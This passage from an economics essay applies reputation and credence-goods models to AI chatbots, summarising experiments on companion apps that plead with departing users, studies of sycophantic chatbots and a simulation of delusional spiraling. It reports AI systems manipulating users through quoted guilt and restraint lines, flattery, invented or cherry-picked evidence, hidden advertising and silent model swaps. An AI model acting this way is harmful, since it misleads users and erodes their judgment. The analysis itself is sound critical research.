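A company's name can also be bought, along with its reputation. In the working-paper version (2000), competent newcomers tend to buy an average reputation and improve it, while inept ones do better by buying a high reputation and depleting it, or by buying a low one. By that logic, users of a well-loved companion app should watch it more closely after somebody buys it.

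Looking up a company's past also takes effort, and few people go back very far. In the model in *Information Acquisition and Reputation Dynamics* (Liu, 2011), customers pay for each piece of a firm's history. An opportunistic firm behaves well until its last misconduct is further back than any customer will look. It then exploits the customers who trust it most and goes back to behaving well.

Mailath and Samuelson work through a simple case with the profits in the table above. Each user sees only what the company did in the previous period, and starts out believing there is at least a 50% chance that the company is the honest kind. In the equilibrium they construct, a selfish company always manipulates after an honest period and manipulates half the time after a manipulative one, so on average it manipulates in two periods out of three. Short records did no harm in Dellarocas's auction model,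 but sellers in that model had no hidden type for buyers to discover.

Users who remember every experience can still misjudge a company if they misunderstand how selfish companies behave. Mailath and Samuelson describe a 2012 model by Jehiel and Samuelson in which users keep count of good and bad experiences but assume that selfish companies manipulate at a steady rate. A patient selfish company first earns their trust if it has to, then manipulates them as often as it can without losing that trust. An AI company that tracks cancellations every day is well placed to find that limit.

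Giving buyers less information can help keep a company honest. In a 2011 model by Ekmekci, a ratings agency sees the noisy evidence about a company and publishes only its current grade. Buyers never learn enough to identify the company's type, so its reputation lasts, and the threat of a low grade keeps it honest except in rare periods of punishment. This depends on the agency grading reliably, which credit rating agencies failed to do before the 2008 financial crisis, when they gave top grades to many mortgage securities that later defaulted.

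### When the right answer looks dishonest

In all these models, caring about reputation leads a company to behave better, at least for a while. In *Bad Reputation*, Ely and Välimäki (2003) found a case in which caring about reputation ruins the market for an honest expert. Their example is a car mechanic. Some cars need a new engine and others just a tune-up, and only the mechanic can tell which. Bad mechanics replace every engine. Motorists can see which repairs a mechanic has done, but not whether the cars needed them.

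An honest mechanic who replaces a worn-out engine looks slightly more like a bad one. When one more replacement would scare off future customers, he does a tune-up instead, even on a car that needs a new engine. Motorists expect this, so they don't hire him.

*When is reputation bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) shows that such cases have in common that customers can stay away and that anything the expert could do to attract them might also be taken as a sign of dishonesty.

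An AI assistant that ought to agree with its users some of the time could end up in the same position. Suppose each user brings one business plan, and half of all plans are good. A sycophantic assistant praises every plan, while an honest one praises only the good ones. Reviews show whether the assistant praised earlier plans, but not whether those plans were good. Each time it praises a plan, the odds that it is honest fall by half, so a probability of 0.7 drops to 0.54 and then to 0.37. A single criticism proves that it isn't a sycophant.

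If users stay away once their belief that the assistant is honest falls below 0.5, an honest assistant at 0.54 will lose them by praising another plan, because praise lowers the belief to 0.37. Its maker therefore has a reason to train it to find fault with a good plan. But if an honest assistant criticises every plan at that point and a sycophantic one praises every plan, neither answer tells users anything about the plan, so they leave at 0.54 instead of 0.37. Praising the first plan, which lowers the belief from 0.7 to 0.54, is now enough to drive users away. The honest assistant has to criticise that plan too, and nobody has a reason to ask it anything.

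Most chatbot users probably aren't this suspicious. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model trusted it more. With these users, the danger is that companies will make chatbots too agreeable. The mechanic's problem is more likely to arise with professional reviewers who test for flattery. If a reviewer marks a chatbot down every time it agrees, without checking whether the user was right, the company can raise its score by making the chatbot disagree more often.

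Ely and Välimäki also found that these losses are avoidable when everyone involved has long-run aims. A subscriber who expects to ask hundreds of questions can put up with a few useless answers while learning what the assistant is like. They can also test it by asking about a plan they know is terrible, which is much cheaper than testing a mechanic with a healthy car.

Forgetting is a less reliable way to keep the market from failing. *Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory* studies motorists who see only recent periods. The market still fails unless they see so few periods that they never learn enough to change their minds about the mechanic.

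Reputation can also shift misconduct toward forms that customers are less likely to notice. In one part of *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, reputation made AI experts less likely to overcharge or to sell a fix too small for the problem. But experts instructed to care about total welfare sold more fixes that were bigger than necessary, and the customer may never find out, as with the unneeded car part.

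### When the model changes and the name doesn't

In the replaced-owner models, customers never see when a new owner takes over. AI companies do something similar every time they put a new model behind the same product name. *Silent Updates* (2026) states that deployed models change, often without notice to users, and that the model a company documented may not be the one it is serving.

Changes in a model's behaviour can be large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. *The Moving Target* (2026) tracked four families of open models through three generations each. Their trustworthiness scores changed by an average of 8 percentage points from one generation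 to the next, 3.6 times the change expected from chance alone.

Bayes' rule can take this into account. Suppose each update has a 0.3 chance of replacing the chatbot's type with a fresh draw, which is honest with probability 0.7 as before. A user whose belief had reached 0.93 after ten uneventful uses should then drop to 0.86, and one who had fallen to 0.37 after a complaint should rise to 0.47. Each update moves the belief 30% of the way back to 0.7. With monthly updates, an experience from six months ago keeps about 12% of its effect.

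Even a user who was certain that the chatbot was honest should lower that belief to 0.91 after an update to the chatbot. This is inconvenient for an honest company, but it also gives the company more reason to stay honest, because a complaint lowers a belief of 0.91 to 0.72 but a belief of 0.99 only to 0.96.

Users can make this correction only if they know that updates happen. A user who has had fifty uneventful uses may assume that the chatbot never changes. If an update then makes it manipulative, with complaints in 20% of uses, this user will need about 68 more uses on average to think manipulation as likely as honesty. A user who had allowed for the update would need about 17. The long good record delays suspicion, much as a respected name does when an inept firm buys it.

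Real users seem closer to the first kind. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research by Zhang and colleagues in which people often kept trusting a system after an update made it worse. It also cites a finding by Pareek and colleagues that merely telling users about an update can help repair trust after a failure. A company that has lost users' trust therefore gains by announcing a new model, because the news raises their beliefs towards the starting point. If users already trust the company, it has reason to keep quiet about the change, since the same news would lower their beliefs towards that point.

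Some evidence about a model stays useful after the model is replaced, because a user can hold one belief about the current model and another about the company that chose to release it. Suppose a careful company releases a well-behaved model 90% of the time and a careless one 40% of the time, and the user thinks there is a 70% chance that the company is careful. For this user, the next model has a 75% chance of being well behaved. If that model is manipulative, the user's belief that the company is careful falls to 28%, and the chance that the following model will be well behaved falls to 54%. If that model is well behaved, the chance for the following model rises to 82%.

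A bad model should lower buyers' trust in its successor, but much less than it lowers their trust in the model itself. Millions of conversations with one model reveal a great deal about that model, but they provide only one observation of how the company chooses what to release. The company's response to complaints is also evidence, as when OpenAI withdrew a 2025 update that had made GPT-4o flatter users, and it still counts after the next release.

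Experience of the model itself, such as whether it pleads with users who say goodbye or praises weak work, should be sorted by model version. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) compares public reviews of the companion app Character AI by the app version available when each was posted. But the app version is only a rough guide to the model version, because a company can change the model on its servers without updating the app.

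Users can't easily detect such a change themselves, either. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models and found large changes on several tasks, but a single version also changed its answer up to 7% of the time when asked the same question again. A user who gets one oddly pushy reply therefore can't tell from it whether the company has changed the model.

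## What users notice and what they reward: the experiments

In the deterrence condition, a company loses nothing by manipulating users unless they notice it (d) and some of them then leave (λ). Since 2025, several research teams have measured approximations of both. They had people use manipulative or flattering chatbots and recorded how long they stayed, how they rated the chatbot and whether they wanted to use it again. The results vary widely by type of manipulation. Users say they would leave a chatbot that bullies them but tend to trust one that flatters them.

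### Staying after goodbye

Most people close a companion app without saying goodbye, which limits what the app can gain by pleading with departing users. De Freitas and colleagues searched old conversation logs for 60 farewell phrases such as "gtg". They found one in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of those with the wellness app Flourish. The share passed one half in the most active conversations. Pleas to stay therefore reach a minority of sessions, but that minority includes many of the keenest users.

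The team tested whether the manipulative replies from its audit of companion apps keep people chatting. It had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion built on GPT-4, and then send a scripted goodbye. Jessie answered with either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative lines copied from the audit. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

All five lines kept people longer. The most effective was a hook that played on the fear of missing out: "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." People who got the hook sent 3.6 more messages on average and stayed for 98 seconds, while those who got the friendly farewell sent 0.23 and stayed for 16 seconds. De Freitas and colleagues describe this as an increase of up to 14 times, but the absolute gain was small. The hook kept people less than a minute and a half longer per goodbye,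 and the extra messages averaged about five words each.

Curiosity explained the effect of the hook, and anger explained part of the effect of the other lines, because some people wrote back to object. Enjoyment explained none of it, but a company that counts messages would still record all of these responses as success. The team also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing after a manipulative reply. In three-quarters of them the user repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% the user was polite about it. One person, whom Jessie had just "grabbed" by the arm, offered to come back after eight that evening.

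The hook worked equally well on a nationally representative sample of 1,160 Americans, and it made no difference whether they had chatted for five minutes or fifteen. Guilt played no part in the first experiment, but we probably can't infer much from that about guilt in real companion apps. The participants were paid and had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. Someone who has talked to the same character every night for a year may find it much harder to leave when it pleads with them to stay.

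### Which replies make people want to quit

The company has to weigh the extra minute against the customers it may lose. In their last experiment, De Freitas and colleagues asked 1,137 people to imagine using an app from a made-up company called Companiona. Each person read one goodbye and one reply, then rated from 0 to 100 how inclined they would be to stop using the app and to speak badly of it. The table shows these ratings beside the number of messages the same tactics produced in the first experiment.

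| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Intent to quit | Intent to criticise the app to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 45.6 | 35.5 |
| Hook ("one more thing") | 3.60 | 43.0 | 35.6 |
| Physical restraint ("No, you're not going") | 1.59 | 73.8 | 67.3 |
| Demand for an answer | 1.46 | 60.2 | 52.0 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 47.9 | 39.2 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 70.0 | 62.1 |

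Restraint, neediness and demands for an answer all made people more inclined to quit. The remark about leaving so soon did not measurably increase that inclination, and neither did the hook, which held people longest.

Participants in the Companiona experiment rated every tactic, including the hook, as more manipulative than the neutral reply. Yet De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are not very good at detecting this kind of manipulation. Both could be right, because asking people how manipulative a message is draws their attention to it, and nobody asks them that inside the app. Even so, the ratings suggest that people can recognise a mild manipulation and not mind it enough to leave.

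Noticing manipulation may still protect users by weakening the hook. De Freitas and colleagues reported in April 2026 that people who perceive manipulative intent are less likely to stay because they are curious. That would reduce the company's gain even if nobody cancelled.

The penalties also depended partly on tone. The more manipulative people found a reply, the more they wanted to quit, but when replies tried to restrain users or made demands, the unpleasant tone mattered about as much. A company could presumably avoid some of the backlash by applying the same pressure more politely.

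These experiments measured what people said they would do about an app that doesn't exist, and such ratings track behaviour only loosely. The neutral reply, "Okay. That's all for now," scored 45.6 for intent to quit, but no real app loses close to half its users because it answered a goodbye that way. The reply is also rather curt, and if that annoyed people, it raised the baseline and made the gentler tactics look less harmful than they are. The 28-point gap between restraint and the neutral reply is good evidence that people dislike restraint, but it can't be read as a value of λ. Participants read only a single exchange, so they had no stored conversations to lose and no fondness for the character.

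The one example of unprompted behaviour came after the first experiment, when a participant posted Jessie's reply on Reddit, where other participants called the chatbot clingy and possessive.

If the companies behind the apps had weighed these gains and penalties, they would have used the hook almost exclusively. In the audit, however, hooks and similar lures made up less than 16% of the manipulative replies, while the three tactics that raised intent to quit made up 54%. The companies may never have compared the tactics, and De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether developers wrote such replies or the models learned them in training. The backlash people describe in a survey may also hardly show up in cancellations, which would have given companies little reason to avoid it. If the backlash is real, it would probably first lead companies to replace those three tactics with hooks.

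### Flattery that earns trust

Users have less reason to object to a chatbot that compliments them than to one that tells them not to leave. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026, Myra Cheng of Stanford University and colleagues first measured how often chatbots side with their users. They gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average. When presented with harmful or dishonest plans, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document, the models endorsed 47% of those on which they took a clear position.

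Three experiments with 2,405 people tested how this affects users. In two, participants imagined being the person in one of the Reddit quarrels and read a reply that either backed or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. One version of the chatbot approved of what they had done about as readily as ordinary commercial models do, while the other disapproved.

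After the live chats, people who had received the chatbot's approval rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who had received its disapproval. They were also 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise mend the relationship. They rated the chatbot's answers as better, trusted its competence and integrity more, and rated themselves 13% more likely to return with a similar question.

Few participants seem to have realised they were being flattered. They often called the approving chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest", and in one experiment the reply swayed people more if they thought its source was objective. Telling people that the reply came from an AI rather than a human made them trust it less but didn't weaken its influence. Changing its tone from warm to machine-like didn't weaken its influence either.

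This is worse for market discipline than if users failed to notice, because a company would lose business by being frank. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem and call for audits of models before release.

That conclusion, though, rests on a comparison with a chatbot that always disapproved. The experiments had no neutral chatbot because, when the team tried neutral replies, people often took them as approval. Some of the 13% may therefore reflect dislike of being criticized. In the Reddit quarrels, criticism can reasonably be treated as the honest answer, since a large group of strangers had reached that verdict. But in people's own conflicts, no outsider knew who was right, so constant disapproval wasn't honest either. An honest chatbot would have sided with some of these people and presumably lost less of their goodwill.

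The team also did not follow participants to see whether they actually returned. Participants said whether they intended to return minutes after a single conversation, before they had apologised or refused to, and before the other person could react.

### When extra flattery stops paying

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) used a different kind of experiment and reached a more optimistic view of the market. They recruited 1,510 Americans in March 2026 and gave each of them ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much to invest in a fund, how much money to share with a stranger and how many dull counting tasks to do for pay. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after about three minutes with a chatbot running on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

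The chatbot came in two versions. The ordinary version imitated consumer products and was already sycophantic, with 62% of the considerations it raised favouring what the user was leaning towards. The other version had one extra instruction, to help users feel confident in their leaning and their reasons, and 77% of the considerations it raised favoured the user's leaning.

Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether flattery drives people further in the direction they already favoured. The ordinary chatbot instead brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is roughly the typical spread in people's choices. It also made their answers more accurate on questions that had a right answer. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% had expected the chatbot to push people apart. A more sycophantic version had no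 moderating effect, but it left choices no more polarised than those of people who decided alone. Apparently the ordinary chatbot raised enough points users hadn't thought of to outweigh its bias.

After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot and said whether they wanted the same one or a different one for a later task. A small random share got what they asked for, which gave everyone a reason to answer truthfully. Extra flattery slightly lowered the results on every measure. Ratings of usefulness fell by 0.07 on a five-point scale and ratings of enjoyment by 0.03. The share of people who wanted the same chatbot again, 65% on average, fell by 1.5 percentage points, though this last result is only weakly significant.

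So users did punish additional sycophancy, but only slightly. In the starting case of the deterrence condition, the company's future profit is worth 90. If every user who asked for a different chatbot were lost for good, which is surely too pessimistic, dλ would be 0.015 and the expected loss 1.35, compared with a gain of 5 from manipulating. Participants cared much more about which model they were talking to. They were over 5 percentage points more likely to want the same chatbot again if it ran on GPT-5.2 rather than the older GPT-4o, so a company with a better model could flatter users considerably more than its rivals do and still keep more of them.

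It isn't clear that people punished flattery because they recognised it. The more sycophantic chatbot made them surer of their decisions than the ordinary one did, although it seems to have improved their accuracy less. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect on people who named flattery as one of their main worries about AI as it had on everybody else.

Conlon and Schwardmann also tested what companies were supplying by sending the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and counting the arguments in the replies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About two-thirds were less sycophantic than the experiment's ordinary chatbot, and all 54 were less sycophantic than the version with the extra instruction. Sycophancy showed no clear upward trend among models released since 2024. This counts against the idea that competition had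 been driving companies to flatter users more and more, though the comparison ends in the spring of 2026.

### A preferred level of flattery

The two studies compared different levels of flattery, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether users reward it. Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot about as approving as commercial products with one that disapproved, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a similarly approving chatbot with one that approved even more. Both results would be expected if users like a chatbot more as flattery increases up to a point, then less beyond it, and if existing products are near that point. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest this when they write that companies may already have matched their models to the level users prefer.

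On this reading, the market limits flattery but doesn't remove it. A company would lose a few users if it made its chatbot gush, and apparently more if it made the chatbot much franker. Gushing lowered the demand for reuse by about 2%, while frankness lowered the return rating by 13%. The comparison is rough because the return rating measures a stated intention, while the demand for reuse comes from choices that had some chance of taking effect.

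Whether that outcome is bad depends on how the present level of flattery affects people, which probably depends a lot on the task. Someone describing a quarrel with their sister may want to hear that they were right, but someone working out the tax on a bonus wants the correct number, and empty encouragement gets in the way. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment were keener to consult the chatbot on complicated questions and on ones with a right answer than on moral ones. But Cheng and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 had sought relationship advice from AI.

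Conlon and Schwardmann reasonably object that the study of conflicts can't show whether ordinary chatbots make people more self-righteous than brooding alone would, because it lacked a group that talked to no chatbot. They concede that flattery may do more harm when someone's identity or self-respect is at stake, as it is in few of their 30 tasks. An experiment could settle the matter if it used real conflicts, included people who talked to no chatbot, tested at least three levels of approval, and ran long enough to see who comes back.

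An average can also hide big differences between users, since some can't stand praise from a machine and others go looking for it. A chatbot that remembers its users could learn to give each of them as much praise as they like, and then hardly anyone would find it excessive.

### Approval in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from ordinary use. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for exchanges that could "disempower" the user. By this they meant that the user might come away with false beliefs, adopt the chatbot's moral judgments in place of their own, or act against their own values.

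Severe cases were rare. The most common, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe risks of any kind were much more frequent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at roughly 8%. Distorted beliefs usually came from sycophancy, and the chatbot invented relatively little. Users asked it to confirm a suspicion or a grand idea about themselves, it did so emphatically, and they built on the confirmation.

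Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down over about a year. Those with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. This is similar to what Cheng and colleagues found among paid participants, but these users were talking to the AI by choice and had real problems to discuss.

But approval was below average for conversations in which users had acted on what the chatbot told them and showed signs of regret. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that the chatbot wrote, then complained that it didn't sound like them or that they should have trusted their own intuition. Approval did not fall below average when users had adopted false beliefs, even if they acted on them.

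The difference fits the distinction between experience and credence features. A message that ends a friendship produces a result within hours, and the user knows who wrote it. A person whom the chatbot has persuaded that colleagues are spying on them gets no such correction, and to them the chatbot is the one adviser who took the danger seriously. Most of the users who had adopted false beliefs showed no regret at all. (Why experience so often fails to teach users is a subject of its own.)

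These ratings are an imperfect measure of what customers reward. Few people rate their conversations, and those who come looking for confirmation may simply be generous raters. The team could detect regret only if the user returned to the same conversation and expressed it, so it probably counted many regretted exchanges as satisfactory. A user can also give a thumbs-down and still renew the subscription.

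Sharma and colleagues found that risky exchanges became more common among the rated conversations, especially after May 2025. That needn't contradict the flat trend that Conlon and Schwardmann found across models, because the same chatbot produces riskier conversations if people bring it more personal questions or trust it more. Sharma's team says it cannot tell which of several causes explains the increase.

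### How users catch flattery and hidden advertising

Some users notice when a chatbot is sycophantic. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied how they notice, using 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 that they collected from the main Reddit forum on ChatGPT.

Stock praise was the easiest sign to notice. One user complained that the chatbot complimented every technical question before answering it. Other methods took more effort. People asked about things they already knew, or asked the same question in two ways and watched the chatbot reverse its position. Some compared its answers with those of Claude, Gemini or older versions of ChatGPT. One user who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up deliberately proposed bad business ideas, and it supported them all. Such a test is easy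 to run, but only people who are already suspicious think of it.

Instead of leaving, many users who caught the chatbot flattering them wrote instructions telling it to be critical or gave it a sterner persona to play. This may well improve the answers they get, but the company keeps the customers who are best at spotting flattery, and everyone who hasn't noticed it goes on using the default. In the deterrence condition, a user can therefore notice flattery and respond to it without adding to λ.

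Others wanted the affirmation. People dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation said it supported them, and Noshin and colleagues argue that removing sycophancy altogether may be a mistake. Some of these users might not object even if they fully understood what the chatbot was doing, and if so, it is hard to call the flattery manipulation. Other people on the same forum compared their need for ChatGPT's approval to an addiction.

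Forum posts can't show how common any of this is. The researchers searched for words associated with sycophancy, so the posts come disproportionately from people who had noticed it. Users who believe ChatGPT's flattery have no reason to complain about it. The researchers estimate from keyword counts that about 9% of the discussion expressed serious concern, but acknowledge that such counts are approximate.

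Undisclosed advertising seems harder to catch than flattery. In *Ads that Talk Back*, Tang and colleagues tested 179 people with a chatbot that worked personalised product recommendations into its answers. Participants had trouble spotting the advertisements and rated answers with unlabelled ones more highly. After they were told about the advertising, they called it manipulative and intrusive and found the answers less trustworthy.

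## Harms that users cannot see even after using the product

People can object to hidden advertising once somebody tells them about it, but with many credence goods nobody can tell users about the harm. Someone who follows a chatbot's pension plan never sees how a better adviser's plan would have performed, so they learn very little about the chatbot's quality as an adviser, even after ten years.

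People already use chatbots for this kind of advice. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) cites consumer reports that 62% to 74% of Gen Z and Millennials in the United States use generative AI to manage their finances.

### Too much, too little or too expensive

Economists distinguish three ways an expert can cheat a customer who knows less. Overtreatment means selling more than the customer needs, undertreatment means selling too little to solve the problem, and overcharging means billing for something the expert didn't supply. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter illustrate all three with a car repair, and an AI adviser could cheat its users in much the same ways.

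| | Car mechanic | AI adviser | What the customer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtreatment | Replaces parts that still worked | Recommends months of paid coaching for a passing worry | The problem goes away |
| Undertreatment | Leaves the fault in place | Reassures someone who needs a doctor, or praises a badly flawed plan | The problem persists, perhaps unnoticed for years |
| Overcharging | Bills for a filter he never changed | Bills for its best model but answers with a cheaper one | An ordinary bill |

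Overtreatment is especially hard to detect because the customer ends up satisfied. Suppose honest and overtreating advisers both give users cause to complain in 5% of uses. A user who is 70% sure that an adviser is honest will still be 70% sure after a complaint, or after a thousand uses without one. In the deterrence condition with false alarms, d then equals f, so the deterrent is zero no matter how patient the company is or how readily its customers leave.

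Undertreatment leaves more evidence, at least when the problem is as obvious as a car that still won't start.

Evidence from medicine suggests that experts treat customers differently when the customers can judge their advice. Dulleck and colleagues cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Doctors can tell when a colleague recommends an operation they don't need, though they may also be healthier or warier of surgery than other people.

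### Products that look good for a while

Users eventually find out that some products are bad, and a company may know better than its customers how long that will take. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2024) models a platform that exploits this knowledge.

At any moment the platform offers a user one of several products at a price it chooses. Each product has a quality of either 1 or 0, which is also its value to the user. The user doesn't observe quality directly and learns about it only from bad news, which only bad products produce. They normally produce it at an average rate γ, but some start out "glossy". Attractive features or delayed costs hide their faults, and they produce no bad news until the gloss wears off, which happens at an average rate ρ. One of the paper's examples is mobile games that draw players in with sophisticated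 graphics and easy early wins, then sell them extras.

While no bad news arrives, the user becomes more confident in the product. If μ₀ is the user's initial belief that it is good, and S(t) is the probability that a bad product would have produced no bad news by time t, the belief at time t is

μ(t) = μ₀ / (μ₀ + (1−μ₀)·S(t))

The platform charges exactly μ(t), the most that the user will pay, so the price rises for as long as nothing goes wrong.

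The user knows that some bad products are glossy and allows for this in S(t), but doesn't realise that the platform can tell *which* products are glossy by studying how similar customers behaved. Such a user, whom economists call naive, therefore draws no conclusion from the platform's choice of which product to offer.

If the platform could not tell which products were glossy, it would offer the one the user thought most likely to be good, and switch to the next when bad news arrived. Because it can tell, it may do better with a different product. Suppose it has two products, and the user thinks each has a 50% chance of being good. Half of all bad products are glossy, and no good ones are. Bad news about a bad product takes two months on average to arrive once no gloss hides it. The platform sees that one product is glossy and therefore worthless. The other is not glossy, which raises its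 chance of being good to two in three. The user can't tell them apart and would pay the same for either.

| How long gloss lasts | Glossy product: chance of no bad news in six months | Other product: chance of no bad news in six months | Price after six months without bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks on average | 7% | 68% | 0.95 |
| Forever | 100% | 68% | 0.66 |

If gloss lasts two weeks, the user will almost certainly recognize the worthless product within six months, so the platform steers them to the other one. Acemoglu and colleagues call this the helpfulness effect, and it leaves the user better off than if the platform had known nothing. If gloss lasts forever, the platform can sell the worthless product indefinitely, at a price that climbs from 0.50 to 0.66 in the first six months, which they call the manipulation effect. They prove that, in general, the platform's information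 benefits both sides when gloss wears off fast enough, but benefits the platform and harms users when it wears off slowly enough.

How slowly the gloss must fade for a platform to favor a glossy product depends partly on how much the platform values the future. Such a product produces no bad news at first, so a platform that cares mostly about the next few weeks may prefer it even if the gloss will be gone in a few months. A low discount factor therefore also does harm here, because it makes more kinds of short-lived appeal worth exploiting.

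A larger range of products can leave users worse off. In the example, each product has a one-in-four chance of being glossy, so the chance that a platform has at least one glossy product is 44% with two products and 94% with ten. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that adding a product raises profits and harms users if gloss is long-lasting, users have similar expectations of all the products, and the platform already offers enough of them. A chatbot can phrase the same advice in countless ways, so a company looking for a version with lasting gloss would probably find one.

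These results depend on users being naive about how much the platform knows. If they understood, they could treat any unexpected recommendation as a sign of manipulation. The paper notes that in such an equilibrium the platform couldn't use its information at all, even to steer users away from bad products. The model also has only one platform. The 2023 working-paper version, *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation*, leaves open what competition would change and what would happen if naive and sophisticated users shared a platform.

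### A careful user and a chatbot that agrees

Asking a chatbot many questions may not lead users to the truth, even if they already distrust the company's recommendations. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a user who reasons perfectly from what the chatbot provides, and found that even this user can fail to learn the truth.

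The user begins undecided about a yes-or-no question whose true answer is yes, such as whether vaccines are safe. In each round the user voices an opinion, and is more likely to voice the one they currently find more probable. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence, each of which points to the truth 60% of the time. In an impartial reply, it reports one of them at random. In a sycophantic reply, it reports whatever best supports the opinion the user just voiced, and invents evidence if necessary. The user believes the chatbot is impartial and updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

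Each report shifts the user's odds by a factor of 1.5, so the user has to hear 12 more reports for the wrong answer than against it to become 99% sure of it. Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy and counted how often this happened within 100 rounds. It almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but the rate was already significantly higher when one reply in ten was sycophantic. When every reply was sycophantic, the user became certain of whichever opinion they voiced first, and the rate reached one half.

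When a user happens to state the wrong answer, the chatbot supports it, so the user finds it more plausible and is more likely to state it again. This happens even though the chatbot's rule doesn't favour the wrong answer. A chatbot that invented evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion, misled far fewer users.

Preventing the chatbot from inventing evidence reduced the problem but did not remove it, because the chatbot could still choose which true evidence to report. When the user voices the wrong opinion, at least one of the two true pieces of evidence supports that opinion 64% of the time. An impartial chatbot would report supporting evidence only 40% of the time.

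The team then simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic. These users started with no idea how sycophantic it was and estimated this along with the answer to their question. Far fewer of them became certain of the wrong answer. But when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic, the rate was still significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the rate fell because constant agreement made the sycophancy easier to detect. A chatbot limited to true statements misled these informed users more than one that made things up.

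Knowing about sycophancy doesn't fully protect users because an honest chatbot also agrees with people who are right. When a user keeps voicing the same opinion, an impartial chatbot will agree 60% of the time if the user is right, and a truthful flatterer will agree 64% of the time if the user is wrong. Reaching even ten-to-one odds on which situation they are in would take the user nearly 700 exchanges on average. The user could learn faster by sometimes arguing the opposite side, since a flatterer tends to support whichever side the user takes. The simulated users do this while they are unsure, but they do it less as their confidence grows, even though that is when they need it most.

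Chandra and colleagues point to two real cases. Eugene Torres, an accountant, came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks believed that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Both men continued to spiral into delusion even after they came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy.

The paper treats its ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well real people could resist. That seems too strong, because a stubborn person who pays little attention to chatbots would resist better. The simulated user has no other source of information, while real people can ask a friend or a doctor, who can give them evidence that doesn't depend on what they said last. The model best describes people who have stopped asking anyone else. Once they are 99% sure of a false belief, they have no complaint to make, which fits the lack of regret among the Claude users who had adopted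 false beliefs.

### Which safeguards worked in the laboratory

If customers can't detect bad advice, perhaps competition or legal rules can protect them where reputation doesn't. Dulleck and colleagues compared these remedies in a laboratory experiment with 936 students. Each market had four sellers and four buyers and ran for 16 rounds. In each round, every buyer had a problem that was equally likely to be minor or serious, and didn't know which it was. A cheap fix cost the seller 2 and solved only minor problems, while a thorough fix cost 6 and solved both kinds. A solved problem was worth 10 to the buyer. Anyone who didn't trade received 1.6.

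Sellers posted a price for each fix. If a buyer accepted, the seller learned what the problem was, chose a fix and decided which price to charge. The buyer then saw the price and whether the problem was gone. Buyers with serious problems could therefore tell when they had been undertreated, but those with minor problems couldn't distinguish an honest seller from one who always used the cheap fix and charged for the thorough one.

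The team varied four conditions. With reputation, buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before. With competition, buyers could choose among all four sellers instead of being assigned one at random. With verifiability, sellers had to charge for the fix they supplied, and with liability, sellers had to solve the problem. Efficiency in the table is the share of possible gains from trade that buyers and sellers achieved.

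| Safeguards | Buyers who traded | Undertreatment | Overcharging | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 53% | 88% | 18% |
| Reputation | 63% | 56% | 62% | 27% |
| Competition | 73% | 73% | 79% | 13% |
| Reputation and competition | 85% | 64% | 62% | 14% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 60% | Impossible | 16% |
| Verifiability, reputation and competition | 93% | 36% | Impossible | 46% |
| Liability | 82% | Impossible | 75% | 84% |
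| Liability, reputation and competition | 98% | Impossible | 66% | 96% |

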